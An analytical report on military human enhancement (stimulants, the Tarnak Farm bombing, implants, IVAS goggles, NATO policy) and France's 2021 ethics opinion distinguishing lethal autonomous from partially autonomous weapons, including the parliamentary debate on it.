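Stimulants are meant to keep soldiers performing well, whereas vaccines protect them from a threat. The US Air Force's bomber command introduced stimulants for pilots in 1960 and its fighter command did so in 1962, according to the US Department of Defense's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* (1996). The usual drug was dextroamphetamine, an amphetamine sold as Dexedrine, which aircrew called a "go pill". The document mentions no reported problems, but it also notes that no data had been formally gathered. After the 1991 Gulf War, the fighter command surveyed its pilots anonymously. Of the 464 who replied, 57% had used stimulants during the fighting, and most of them considered the drugs essential to the mission.

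The Air Force's chief of staff, Merrill McPeak, stopped the practice in 1992. The service reinstated Dexedrine in 1996, and it was soon in regular use on very long flights. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* reports that bomber crews took it on 97% of their shorter sorties but only 58% of the longer ones. One reason was that some mission profiles gave the pilots little chance to nap in the aircraft. Almost all who took the drug said it helped, though they were judging their own performance. The difference between the shorter and longer sorties supports the French committee's insistence on comparing a drug with the alternatives.

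Today each service decides which aviators may use stimulants and when. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025) identified no Pentagon-wide policy that standardises the conditions. All the services authorise dextroamphetamine, and the Air Force also allows modafinil. Use is voluntary in every service and requires a unit commander's authorisation. A flight surgeon prescribes a limited quantity and monitors the pilot. The services treat rest and limits on flying hours as the first remedy for fatigue.

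An Air Force consent form from around the time of the Afghanistan war told pilots that the decision to take Dexedrine was theirs alone, according to *US Pilots Stay Up Taking 'Uppers'*, a press story reposted by the Media Awareness Project. But the form added that a commander, advised by the flight surgeon, could find a pilot who declined the drug unfit for a given mission. The choice was therefore not fully voluntary, since a pilot who declined could lose the mission, much as the soldier in Florence Parly's vaccine example loses the deployment.

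According to the same form, the FDA had not approved Dexedrine for managing fatigue, so the drug appears to be "unapproved for its applied use" under section 1107. It is less clear whether the section's duty to notify applies. That duty arises when the secretary requests or requires someone to take a drug, and the services say pilots choose for themselves whether to take Dexedrine.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

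On the night of 17 April 2002 two American F-16 pilots, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, were returning from a long patrol over Afghanistan. Both had used go pills. Near Kandahar they saw gunfire from Canadian soldiers on an exercise at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training site that coalition troops used as a firing range. Schmidt asked to fire his cannon at the spot, and a controller in a radar aircraft told him to stand by, then to hold fire. Seconds later Schmidt declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

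In *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, Kozaryn (2002) reported for the American forces' press service that a coalition board led jointly by an American and a Canadian general blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline. The board found that failings in the pilots' immediate command had contributed to the bombing but had not caused it. Canada's separate Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002) also put the proximate fault on the two pilots and cleared the soldiers on the ground of blame.

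The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry found that the pilots' squadron had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the attack, so neither the pilots nor the controllers in the radar aircraft knew about the range. Schmidt, who seems to have seen what he expected to see, mistook part of an infantry section for an anti-aircraft weapon. He then failed to mark the position properly, so the controllers lacked the coordinates they needed to connect the gunfire with the exercise.

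The investigators also considered the pills and did not think they had played a part. A Canadian Press story, which RoyalHighlander reposted as *Amphetamines May Have Contributed To Friendly Fire Incident, Says ABC Report*, quoted the Canadian report's passage on the pills. Both pilots had tried the drug on the ground beforehand without side effects. Their blood and urine tests after the bombing were normal, apart from a low positive result that confirmed one pilot's account of taking it. The coalition board's medical adviser concluded that the go pills had not impaired either pilot's performance.

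The pilots' lawyers disagreed, arguing that the drug had impaired the men's judgement and that commanders had pressured them to take it. No court martial tested that argument. The military dropped the manslaughter and assault charges in 2003, and a general later found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay by $5,672, according to Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm* (2014), a flight doctors' blog post that quotes the press coverage at length.

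Some of the scientific evidence supports the investigators. In three studies in the 1990s, helicopter pilots who had been awake for 40 hours flew set manoeuvres better on 10 milligrams of Dexedrine than on a placebo. The psychopharmacologist Charles Schuster thought lack of sleep was a more likely cause of the Tarnak Farm incident than the drug. But flying set manoeuvres is a different task from deciding whether distant flashes are hostile. Jon Morgenstern, an addiction researcher, said the amphetamines might have made the Tarnak Farm pilots feel more threatened.

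The inquiries' conclusion still seems the better one, because missing information, a strong expectation of attack and disregard of an order explain the bombing without the drug. Neither these factors nor a blood test can show what Schmidt would have done without the pill. The French committee's worry about devices that take over a soldier's decision to fire already applies in a weaker form to a pill, because someone who took it under some pressure has a reason to share the blame with whoever supplied it.

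### Cyborg Soldier 2050

The Pentagon has also looked much further ahead than the French committee's ten years. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019) reports a year-long study of machines physically integrated with the body, conducted for the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Such integration is close to the French idea of crossing the body barrier. The study group reviewed research, convened panels of specialists and tested its predictions on 50 experts at a workshop. According to a disclaimer, the findings are not official policy.

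The group thought four enhancements technically feasible by 2050 or earlier:

- **Eyes.** An implant over the retina, or eventually an artificial eye, would let a soldier see infrared and other wavelengths, and identify and share targets.
- **Muscles.** Optical threads under the skin would stimulate muscles with pulses of light, a technique known as optogenetics.
- **Ears.** Modified or replaced parts of the middle and inner ear would block the noise of explosions, amplify faint sounds and later transmit speech that the soldier only imagines.
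- **Brain.** Implanted electrodes would carry data both ways, so that a soldier could control drones and weapons by thought and receive information from them.

Emanuel and colleagues expected the brain implant to matter most. They predicted that specialised operators such as drone crews, pilots and special forces would be using early versions by 2030, but acknowledged that researchers did not yet know whether implanted electrodes could be removed without lasting effects. They also doubted that anyone would give up a healthy eye, and expected soldiers to accept such devices first as treatment for injuries.

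The muscle implant would be the hardest to reconcile with the French prohibitions. Emanuel and colleagues suggested that its controller could take over the movement of a soldier's limbs, so that a novice could perform a complex task like a professional. If the task were aiming and firing a rifle, it would be hard to say that the soldier had pulled the trigger. They did discuss a related danger, that an enemy might hack the controller, and warned that even suspicion of this could destroy trust within a unit.

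They made seven recommendations, none of which ruled out a technology. Some called for the Pentagon to run war games, discuss enhanced troops with NATO allies, and develop legal, security and ethical frameworks that could keep up with the technology. Another was to research the devices' safety before fielding them and track their long-term effects. They also wanted the whole country, including industry, to coordinate its investment, because they believed Chinese research was outpacing American efforts.

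The two recommendations on public opinion are more unusual. The first was to survey attitudes around the world. Emanuel and colleagues pointed out that nobody had verified the common American assumption that rivals have fewer scruples about enhancement. Most of their evidence about attitudes concerned Americans. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of 4,726 people, 69% said they would be worried about brain chips that improved concentration. The second recommendation was to reverse the "negative cultural narratives" around enhancement, which the group traced to films and books. It argued that more accurate depictions would also help the public raise valid concerns. That may be so, but the recommendation treats reluctance mainly as an obstacle to remove, when the people worried about brain chips may have understood them well.

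Some of the group's questions extended beyond the armed forces, including whether captured enhanced soldiers keep the usual Geneva Convention protections, who is liable when an implant malfunctions, and whether a veteran with recording equipment in the eye may enter a gym. The American study left most of these questions for later frameworks, whereas the French committee had made a safe return to civilian life a condition.

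Drugs could also be given automatically. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, published an article on a network of body sensors that could trigger the release of medicines. It suggested extending the system's use from protecting soldiers to improving their mental and physical performance with drugs. Pilots today decide whether to take each go pill, but soldiers using an automatic system would have to consent much earlier, before they knew what situation they would face.

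### Brain interfaces without surgery

Surgery is the main reason a healthy soldier would refuse a brain implant, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has tried to develop brain interfaces that don't require it. It launched the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme in 2018 and chose six research teams the following year. The programme was designed for able-bodied service members, who might one day use the technology to direct a swarm of drones or work with a computer system during a complex mission.

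DARPA's target was a portable device that could read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in no more than 50 milliseconds. Some teams worked entirely from outside the head, using light, ultrasound or magnetic fields. Others proposed tiny particles that would reach the brain without surgery and convert signals between neurons and an external device. DARPA called this second approach "minutely invasive", and it is the only one of the two that would count as augmentation under the French definition.

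The results have been partial. In 2022 a team led by Rice University used magnetic fields to heat nanoparticles in the brains of genetically modified fruit flies, which spread their wings in less than a second. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory reported that a holographic imaging system had detected movements of a few tens of nanometres in brain tissue during neural activity, recorded through the scalp and skull. The first experiment sent a simple signal to the brain and the second read one, but no N3 team is publicly known to have combined the two functions in a portable device for people, which is what a soldier would need.

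### A headset that made soldiers ill

Equipment worn on the head has reached soldiers much sooner. The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), based on Microsoft's HoloLens goggles, put maps, night vision and the positions of other soldiers in front of the wearer's eyes. In March 2021 the Army announced a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. A year later, the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste the money on a device soldiers might not want to use.

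The warning proved justified in June 2022, when most of the infantry who tried the first version in an operational test reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea, eyestrain or dizziness. The soldiers also hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them than with their existing equipment. The Army ordered a redesign with a slimmer display but never gave it the full test planned for 2025.

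Microsoft handed the contract to the defence company Anduril that April. The Army cancelled the test due the same month and no longer intends to test, buy or field any version of IVAS, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The Army has instead started a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command.

The Army is spending more cautiously on the new effort. In September 2025 it awarded Anduril $159 million and Rivet $195 million to build competing prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Adding software to goggles the Army already owns could be cheaper. Munoz, in *Special Report*, wrote that L3Harris and Anduril were preparing such a version of an existing night-vision device for an Army exercise in the summer of 2026. In August 2026,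 more than five years after the IVAS production agreement, the Army was still working on prototypes. Anduril had recently given it headsets to test and was preparing for the next phase of prototyping, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The software matters as much as the goggles. The Congressional Research Service quotes Anduril as saying that its Lattice platform uses AI to detect, track and classify objects of interest around the wearer. A soldier wearing the goggles would face the same difficulty as the Griffon crew, except that the red rectangles would appear in front of both eyes.

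The French opinion on augmentation would not cover a headset such as IVAS, yet IVAS made most of its testers unwell, while nearly all the B-2 pilots who took an amphetamine reported a benefit. This supports Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's doubts about using the body barrier to decide what is acceptable. However, because IVAS is a headset, the Army could abandon it without operating on soldiers.

### No American list of prohibitions

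No US body is publicly known to have issued limits on soldier enhancement comparable to the French bans on genetic augmentation, on interference with a soldier's free will in firing and on changes that would prevent a return to civilian life. The rules that apply to American soldiers are consent laws, the services' rules on stimulants and the ordinary regulation of medicines and research. These can block an unsafe or untested product, but they give little guidance on a medically safe one that makes its user too willing to shoot.

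In the United States, Emanuel and colleagues called for ethical frameworks in 2019. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that Congress direct the Pentagon to consult widely and define principles for the ethical use of biotechnology by the military. This recommendation implies that adequate principles did not already exist.

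The American consent rules have one advantage over the French limits, which is that a soldier can invoke section 1107 in court. This would make it easier to contest an unapproved injection. An engineer, however, could more easily learn from the French limits which implants the ministry should never request. The United States also regulates the weapons an enhanced soldier might control, but that policy covers human judgement over the use of force and does not address whether the person exercising that judgement has been enhanced.

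### The British-German paper

In May 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence's think tank (the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre) and the German armed forces' planning office published *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*. The paper binds neither government. The ministry's *Human Augmentation* page presents it as a foundation for more detailed research and development.

The paper argues that drones and autonomous systems could greatly increase what one soldier can do, but that people struggle to keep up with them, so the connection between people and machines has to improve. Drone Wars UK's *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), a critical summary by a group that campaigns against armed drones, noted that the paper described humans as the "weakest link" in modern warfare and called it disturbing. Like the French committee, the British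 and German planners worried about falling behind rival armies, but they also worried that soldiers would fall behind their own equipment.

The paper's best-known claim is that there may be a moral obligation to augment people. The German Bundeswehr's summary, *Human Augmentation*, says more cautiously that a growing obligation to give people access to augmentation may arise in future, at least where it improves their health and general welfare. Vaccines are the easiest example, because withholding one that could protect soldiers from a disease at little risk would be hard to defend.

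That argument has limited application in combat. A duty to offer people something good for them leaves them free to decline it, and it does not support giving a soldier an implant that makes them more effective but less healthy. The full paper is more open about the motive in such cases, predicting that national interest, not any explicit ethical argument, will ultimately determine whether countries use augmentation. Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues had accused the French committee of much the same reasoning.

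In a blog post that June, the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (2021) wrote that Britain, like the French, wanted to understand and prepare for the dangers of augmentation. It warned that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare. The French committee had shared the concern about falling behind but had also set prohibitions.

*Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence* (Casey, Pattyn and colleagues, 2025) is a review in a military medical journal by researchers from the British defence ministry, Belgium and the Netherlands. Another group has proposed nine ethical principles for augmentation in defence, including necessity, dignity, informed consent, privacy and continuing review. These resemble the French grid more closely than anything in the 2021 paper. The researchers asked serving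 personnel how important and appropriate the principles were, according to Bielefeld University's *New paper by Sebastian Sattler on ethical principles concerning human augmentation*. The study had nine focus groups and 43 survey participants, so it could show how soldiers reason about the principles but not how widely they accept them.

### NATO's strategy

NATO adopts its strategies by consensus, so France, Britain, Germany and the United States have all endorsed its strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement technologies. The alliance's defence ministers approved it in February 2024, and NATO (2024) released a public version on 12 April, calling it the first international strategy of its kind. The strategy defines enhancement technologies by their result: they "enable individuals to operate beyond normal human limits or abilities", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NATO plans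 to ‘leverage human enhancement technologies’*. That could describe an implant, a drug or a powered suit, so the definition would cover Parly's Iron Man, whom the French committee had left out.

The allies want to exploit these technologies and protect themselves against hostile use by states and other groups. The legal news service JD Supra reported that six core principles, beginning with lawfulness, guide responsible use. Allies apply them through their own laws and procedures, and NATO cannot inspect a member's medical research or forbid an implant. The United States has no principles of its own on soldier enhancement, so even a general commitment adds something. The NSCEB (2024) welcomed the strategy within days and praised its openness about security and responsible use.

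By late 2025, NATO had barely begun the harder work of applying its principles. A briefing sheet for a NATO (2025) biotechnology conference included questions for participants on how to define human enhancement in defence, which capabilities it should improve and how the alliance's principles should guide its adoption. NATO was still asking how to define enhancement, which suggests it had not settled what it would allow.

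Investors can also apply such principles. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund backed by 24 allies, included NATO's principles of responsible use in the investment strategy it published in July (NIF, 2026). A fund can refuse money to a company whose product breaches the principles, which gives it more leverage than the alliance has over a national laboratory. But neither France nor the United States was among the fund's founding investors, so the fund does not control the money for their soldier programmes.

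## France's 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons

The French government had already renounced fully autonomous weapons when Florence Parly asked the committee for an opinion on autonomous weapons in January 2020. In an April 2019 speech, she had promised that the Terminator would not parade on Bastille Day. The committee therefore mainly had to determine which weapons France had renounced and what should happen to the rest.

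In its opinion of 29 April 2021, the Defence Ethics Committee rejected lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, or SALA in French) outright and accepted partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS, or SALIA) on conditions. Most of its 25 guidelines concern PALWS.

Unlike in 2020, the committee set no time horizon, because weapons stay in service for decades while their technology changes quickly. It included cyber weapons that can kill, for example by disabling a hospital, but left decision support systems for later work.

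### The two definitions

The committee disliked the word "autonomous" because, in philosophy, autonomy is the ability to set one's own rules, and it thought no machine had this ability. People write a machine's software, including any rule that lets the machine disregard other rules. The committee adopted the more modest meaning used in robotics, where a robot is autonomous if it can compute and carry out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, independently of other agents but according to specifications that people have given it.

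The opinion defined a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. Under this definition, the system can also compute decisions and act on them "without any assessment of the situation by human military command".

A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) is one to which commanders can assign tasks in critical functions, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. Commanders remain responsible, and they must first assess the situation and also set limits of time and space and other conditions. The system needs technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report.

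### Sorting four weapons

The committee classed an underwater mine that detects a warship and explodes as an automated weapon, not a LAWS or a PALWS, because it is a simple mechanism with one main sensor and one main reaction. Committee member Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, explained that such weapons always react in the same way to the same stimulus and do not need to adapt, because their environment does not change. But a mine's surroundings do change, since a merchant ship may pass over it. The committee excluded the mine because it is simple, even though no person controls it or approves the explosion.

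The opinion also does not cover remotely piloted drones such as the Reaper, because their crews do from a distance everything they would otherwise do on board. This is true even if the drone has automated functions, such as flying home when the radio link fails.

A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. It is a PALWS if a commander has assessed the situation and confined it to a particular area, period and type of target, and if it cannot change those limits. Jeangène Vilmer named the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 as possible examples. The definition allows commanders to assign both identification and engagement to the machine, so no one has to approve the dive.

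The same munition would be a LAWS if its software could rewrite its own rules of engagement. Suppose a commander sent it to destroy radar vehicles in one valley before dawn and it found none. The software might then add lorries to its target list or extend the search to the next valley, and the munition might strike before any officer had considered who else was on the road.

Other weapons are harder to categorise. The Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships, detects, classifies and engages incoming threats without human intervention once in operation. The committee used it to illustrate how hard it would be to investigate an incident involving a PALWS, but Jeangène Vilmer counted some air defence systems as merely automated.

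The definition of a LAWS also has two parts, and a weapon must meet both. If a careless commander released a munition with fixed rules and no time limit, the munition would break the conditions for PALWS without becoming a LAWS. The committee seems to have anticipated this problem, because it wrote that the distinction could not depend only on people using a system properly, and asked for certification and design features that would prevent misuse.

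### The grounds for refusing LAWS

The committee's most distinctive argument concerned the chain of command. French military discipline makes commanders fully responsible for the orders they give and subordinates responsible for carrying them out. If a weapon acted on a rule that no officer had set, nobody would have ordered its action. President Emmanuel Macron had made a similar argument in 2018, when he said that LAWS would abolish all accountability.

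The committee also made this argument on constitutional grounds. Under the French constitution, political leaders must be free to decide how to use the armed forces, and military leaders answer to the president and the government for every engagement. A weapon that extended its own mission, perhaps across a border, would take part of that decision away from the political leaders.

These objections would apply however well the machine performed, because even a LAWS that never harmed a civilian would be acting outside its orders. The committee also objected that LAWS would offer no assurance of complying with international humanitarian law. It gave the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. The right response depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings, and even soldiers do not always resolve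 such cases the same way. Better software might eventually handle them, which would weaken this objection.

The committee also thought that using LAWS would undermine the dignity of French soldiers and contradict their commitments to honour, humanity and the controlled use of force. It warned of an identity crisis within the forces if machines had the task of opening fire.

Other critics are more concerned with the dignity of the people killed. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) summarised these critics' argument that leaving the decision to kill to a machine violates the target's dignity, however sophisticated the machine is. That would also count against many PALWS, whereas the committee's own argument about dignity does not, because the committee held that assigning certain functions to a PALWS is not in itself contrary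 to a soldier's honour or dignity.

The committee wanted France to refuse to manufacture or export LAWS as well as to use them.

### Research into weapons France refuses

The committee nevertheless called continued research into autonomy in lethal weapons "legitimate and vital". It expected terrorist groups and some states to seek LAWS regardless of the effects on civilians or even on their own troops, and it wanted French forces to be able to counter them. It also feared that France would fall behind in science and technology, as it had when defending research on augmented soldiers. The same research could produce weapons with limited autonomy that fitted French principles.

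Researchers would have to work within a strict ethical framework, with control procedures to prevent a gradual shift towards weapons that escape human control. This framework could be difficult to apply because engineers testing a defence against LAWS may need a system that behaves like one, and the committee did not say whether building an experimental copy would count as manufacture.

In June 2026, the Assemblée nationale's European affairs committee examined a draft resolution in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (Pribetich, 2026) records the debate. Constance Le Grip, from the president's party, proposed adding a passage on not hampering research. Pribetich, the deputy who drafted the resolution and a former researcher, agreed that research helps a country understand what less scrupulous states are developing. But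 he argued that scientists told to develop autonomous systems will end up producing killer robots, so research needs limits too. He said some researchers in private companies would be relieved not to have that goal. The deputies rejected Le Grip's amendment.

### Five benefits and five guarantees

The committee listed five benefits of PALWS: performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence. Performance largely concerns speed and numbers. Missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound leave people very little time to respond, and a swarm of small armed drones may present more targets than a crew can handle. The committee used "pertinence" to mean coping with large amounts of sensor data and getting through strong enemy defences.

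The committee expected precision to improve because software can consider more factors when it identifies a target or estimates collateral damage, and because soldiers would be less tired and stressed. Machines could also protect soldiers by clearing routes of improvised bombs or working in contaminated areas. Permanence refers to machines' ability to stay at sea or in the air longer than a human crew could.

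The committee supported these claims with reasoning and official forecasts but no trial results. The argument from speed is convincing for missile defence, where a human decision may come too late and the target is an object. It is much weaker for a munition that circles over a road for an hour, because a human may have time to decide.

The committee also described risks that could cancel out some of the benefits. Faster operations could escalate a conflict. Soldiers less involved in the decision might trust the machine blindly or lose confidence in their ability to take over. Political leaders might use PALWS where force was not fully justified, because none of their own soldiers would be in danger. The committee added that designers must not treat people as a last resort who take control whenever the automated functions fail.

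The committee therefore said France should consider PALWS only with five guarantees: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. Command means keeping a clear chain of responsibility. For risk control, engineers and officers should analyse the ethical risks from the first specification onwards and learn from each use. Compliance requires legal reviews throughout a weapon's life. The committee drafted questions for the reviewers, including what the system must do when it is uncertain about a target and how late commanders can still cancel an attack.

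Competence covers training everyone from operators to theatre commanders, and making engineers and diplomats aware of the risks. Confidence depends on testing and certifying critical functions, most thoroughly those with a large impact and little supervision. It also depends on France keeping national control of the technology.

### The mission framework

The command guarantee contains the most specific limits. For every mission, commanders must define a framework covering the target, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. A PALWS must never operate without this framework, and it must not be able to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes. Only the chain of command may change the targets during a mission or cancel the mission, and it must evaluate the consequences of any lethal action.

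Suppose an officer sends four loitering munitions to attack self-propelled guns in a valley between two and four in the morning, and forbids strikes near a village. One munition detects two guns and passes the position of the second to another munition. The guidelines allow this because the task remains within the framework the officer set. If the second gun drives over a ridge into the next valley, the munitions must not follow it, and neither may assign the other to do so without prior approval. In an emergency, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate a new framework before they continue the pursuit.

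The committee was more hesitant about software that learns during a mission, which could behave in ways nobody intended. It suggested limiting machine learning to the time between missions, so engineers could control the data and check the changes. However, in its formal guideline, the committee asked only for clear conditions on learning during a mission.

The committee also asked for mechanisms to keep humans in control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". The options it listed were self-destruction if communication fails, constant contact with command, tracking of the machine's position, a device to abort the manoeuvre and orders confirmed by two different means.

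Emergency deactivation is required only "if necessary", so some PALWS might not have it. The French joint doctrine centre's definition of a semi-autonomous system, which the committee reproduced, also allows forces to cut communication deliberately for stealth. If the link breaks unintentionally, the system must keep strictly to the last framework it received, which may include instructions to return or stand by. A munition flying without a link would follow the officer's instructions but could not receive a warning that a refugee convoy had entered the valley. The officer would have to rely on having set limits narrow enough to make such an event unlikely.

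### A ban on machines nobody has built

Campaigners were criticising the French position before the committee existed. In April 2018 Wareham (2018), coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote to the French government, urging France to support a treaty and pass its own legislation instead of settling for "ineffective half-measures". That November, a French-language report by Human Rights Watch (2018) included a chapter on what it called France's "trouble jeu", or murky game.

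Taddeo and Blanchard later made the criticism more precise by comparing 12 official definitions of autonomous weapons. The 2016 French definition they examined describes LAWS as future systems with no human supervision or link to the chain of command. They argued that such a definition diverts attention from the weapons that armies have or will soon have. A state that promises to ban these systems gives up only hypothetical machines, and its promise does not cover those under development.

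The committee's 2021 definition is a little wider, because it could include a weapon with a radio link to its commanders. But the objection still largely applies. The committee cited a parliamentary report that found LAWS did not yet exist. The joint doctrine centre describes a fully autonomous system as one that nobody can control or deactivate, which hardly any army would want to buy.

Jeangène Vilmer raised this objection himself and called it a legitimate concern. He acknowledged that nobody wants full autonomy, because it would make a weapon unpredictable and therefore militarily useless. But he denied that the committee had set out to legitimise any category of weapon. In his view, the ordinary term "autonomous" wrongly suggests that a weapon is either autonomous or not, whereas armed forces will add autonomy by degrees. Separating PALWS from LAWS focuses the debate on the weapons that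 matter, and whether a PALWS is acceptable then depends on the conditions.

His reply explains why the committee gave so much space to PALWS, but it does not make the refusal of LAWS any more demanding. France has ruled out weapons that armies do not want, and the ministry can interpret the guidelines for those they do. The refusal may still matter later, because the committee thought LAWS could become possible in the medium term, and Taddeo and Blanchard accepted that limits set in advance can help regulation get ahead of technology.

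### Weapons that select people

French members of the campaign use a much broader definition. Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues (2024), from four organisations including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International France, defined autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them based on sensor processing instead of human inputs. This definition would include the loitering munition in the valley. American policy defines autonomous weapons almost as broadly but permits some of them.

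Fortin and colleagues argued that letting machines choose whom to kill crosses a moral red line, because an algorithm cannot grasp the value of human life. They also doubted that AI could distinguish combatants from civilians. Later that year Human Rights Watch (2024) and two other organisations described loitering munitions in Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya as part of a "dangerous slippery slope".

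In May 2021, shortly after the Defence Ethics Committee finished its opinion, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, according to ActuIA's *Report calls for new treaty to protect people from killer robots*. The French definitions do not distinguish between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects. The committee acknowledged that French doctrine calls some weapons semi-autonomous that the ICRC would call autonomous, and that this difference affects how to classify certain weapons already in service.

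Other passages suggest that a PALWS could attack people. One of the committee's questions for legal reviewers is whether a system should be able to open fire without human intervention on enemies as well as their equipment. The committee also thought it could be legitimate for a PALWS to attack a vehicle that had entered a prohibited zone and might have people inside, if there were sufficient guarantees against collateral damage. A PALWS could therefore kill someone whom no soldier had individually chosen or seen.

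Official descriptions of the opinion have been more reassuring. *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation, cites an announcement that people stay central to any decision to use lethal force. Pribetich's 2026 report describes PALWS as leaving the final decision to engage to a human. But the committee's definition allows commanders to assign engagement itself to the machine, so these descriptions are accurate only if setting the limits before launch counts as the final decision.

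The two sides also disagree about responsibility. Human Rights Watch argued that it would be legally difficult, and perhaps unjust, to convict operators for a weapon's actions if they could neither foresee nor control them. Jeangène Vilmer replied that responsibility would be difficult but not impossible to establish. He cited law professor Marco Sassòli's argument that autonomy does not break the causal chain, and compared the problem to a crash involving an aircraft on autopilot.

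The answer probably depends on the weapon. An officer who limits a munition to attacking one type of gun in one valley can foresee most of what it will do. The committee also wanted the forces to define everyone's responsibilities in advance, which would help investigators identify who had failed. But the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the committee reproduced in an appendix, generally requires intent and knowledge for a crime. An officer who set reasonable limits and was unlucky would have neither, so there might be nobody to convict.

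### Overriding the specifications

In paragraph 55, the committee explained that a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), unlike a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS), is likely to contain software that can change its own decision-making rules and exceed the mission's geographic and time limits. It conceded, however, that it could not rule out "exceptional cases" in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage and might be acceptable to commanders. It concluded that technical or organisational safeguards must separate the two classes.

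This exception weakens the refusal, since by the committee's own account a LAWS is dangerous because it can break its specifications. A later paragraph adds to the difficulty by saying that a PALWS may contain learning software that can change its own rules, or those of another PALWS, during a mission. Such a weapon appears to meet the first part of the definition of a LAWS.

These passages can be reconciled if the software may work out a new rule but the weapon cannot act on it until the chain of command approves it, as the guidelines on urgent situations require. A PALWS would then differ from a LAWS because a reliable safeguard would prevent it from changing its rules without commanders' approval. This would satisfy the argument from the chain of command, because an officer would have approved every new rule. It would offer less protection to civilians, since an officer under attack could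 approve a change in seconds, relying on the machine's own data about the situation.

Pribetich made the related criticism that the French criterion is too formal and open to circumvention. He wrote that states could build weapons just below the threshold while keeping the ability to switch them quickly to greater autonomy, and that they would inevitably make that switch in wartime. He compared the problem, with reservations, to thresholds in nuclear arms control. The committee had asked for a regulated technical and operational process whenever the forces change a PALWS's field of use, which would slow such a switch. But this process is internal, and the committee had already accepted that commanders might sometimes have good reason to override the specifications.

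### The distinction in parliament

In June 2026 Pribetich described the 2021 opinion as the basis of current French doctrine on LAWS. The government has also proposed the same two-part approach for an international agreement, as it explained in a written reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

Despite his criticism, Pribetich supported an amendment by Le Grip that wrote the distinction into the draft resolution. Le Grip argued that the original definition covered missile defences and targeting aids that French forces already had or were developing. As amended, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2026) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system able to select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. It excludes PALWS, which it describes as systems with autonomous functions under human control. A loitering munition confined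 to one valley fits the definition but also seems to fit the exception.

The deputies disagreed about what counts as human control. Le Grip wanted the text to call for "appropriate" control, which would vary with the weapon and mission. It could include work done beforehand, such as checking data, testing the system and limiting where and when it operates. Under this approach, stricter control before launch permits more autonomy afterwards. Pribetich insisted on "effective" control, meaning that a person understands the system, can detect its errors and has the time and power to stop it. The deputies kept the word "effective" in the text.

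The committee's framework easily meets the first standard. It meets the second only for weapons that remain in contact with someone who can intervene, and would exclude the silent munition. In a separate amendment on armed drones, Green deputies in the Assemblée nationale argued that some loitering munitions can already operate as autonomously as LAWS. They wanted the law to guarantee that a human always supervises the forces' new drones.

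The foreign affairs committee then examined the resolution on 15 July. Lecoq (2026), in *Amendement n° AE9*, proposed deleting the exception for PALWS because the distinction risked causing confusion and did not appear in the latest international negotiating text. Nobody moved the amendment. The committee adopted *Amendement n° AE20* (Pribetich, 2026), which added the word "lethal" to the title so that the resolution would not cover non-lethal or support equipment.

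In the text it adopted in June, the European affairs committee also asked for a public clarification of France's position on autonomy in lethal weapons. In a declaration of 10 November 2026, France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) called on the country to press for binding international rules, using the wider term "autonomous weapon systems".

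## France's 2022 and 2025 opinions on networked soldiers and AI advice

A networked soldier sees, reports and acts through shared data links, displays and decision aids. In an opinion of 13 April 2022, the Defence Ethics Committee considered how such soldiers exercise judgement. The Ministère des Armées published it as *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022). The committee returned to the subject in January 2025 with an opinion on military AI, which the ministry published in English as *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. In most of the situations these opinions cover, a person still decides whether to use force, but a machine has selected what that person sees and may have suggested what to do.

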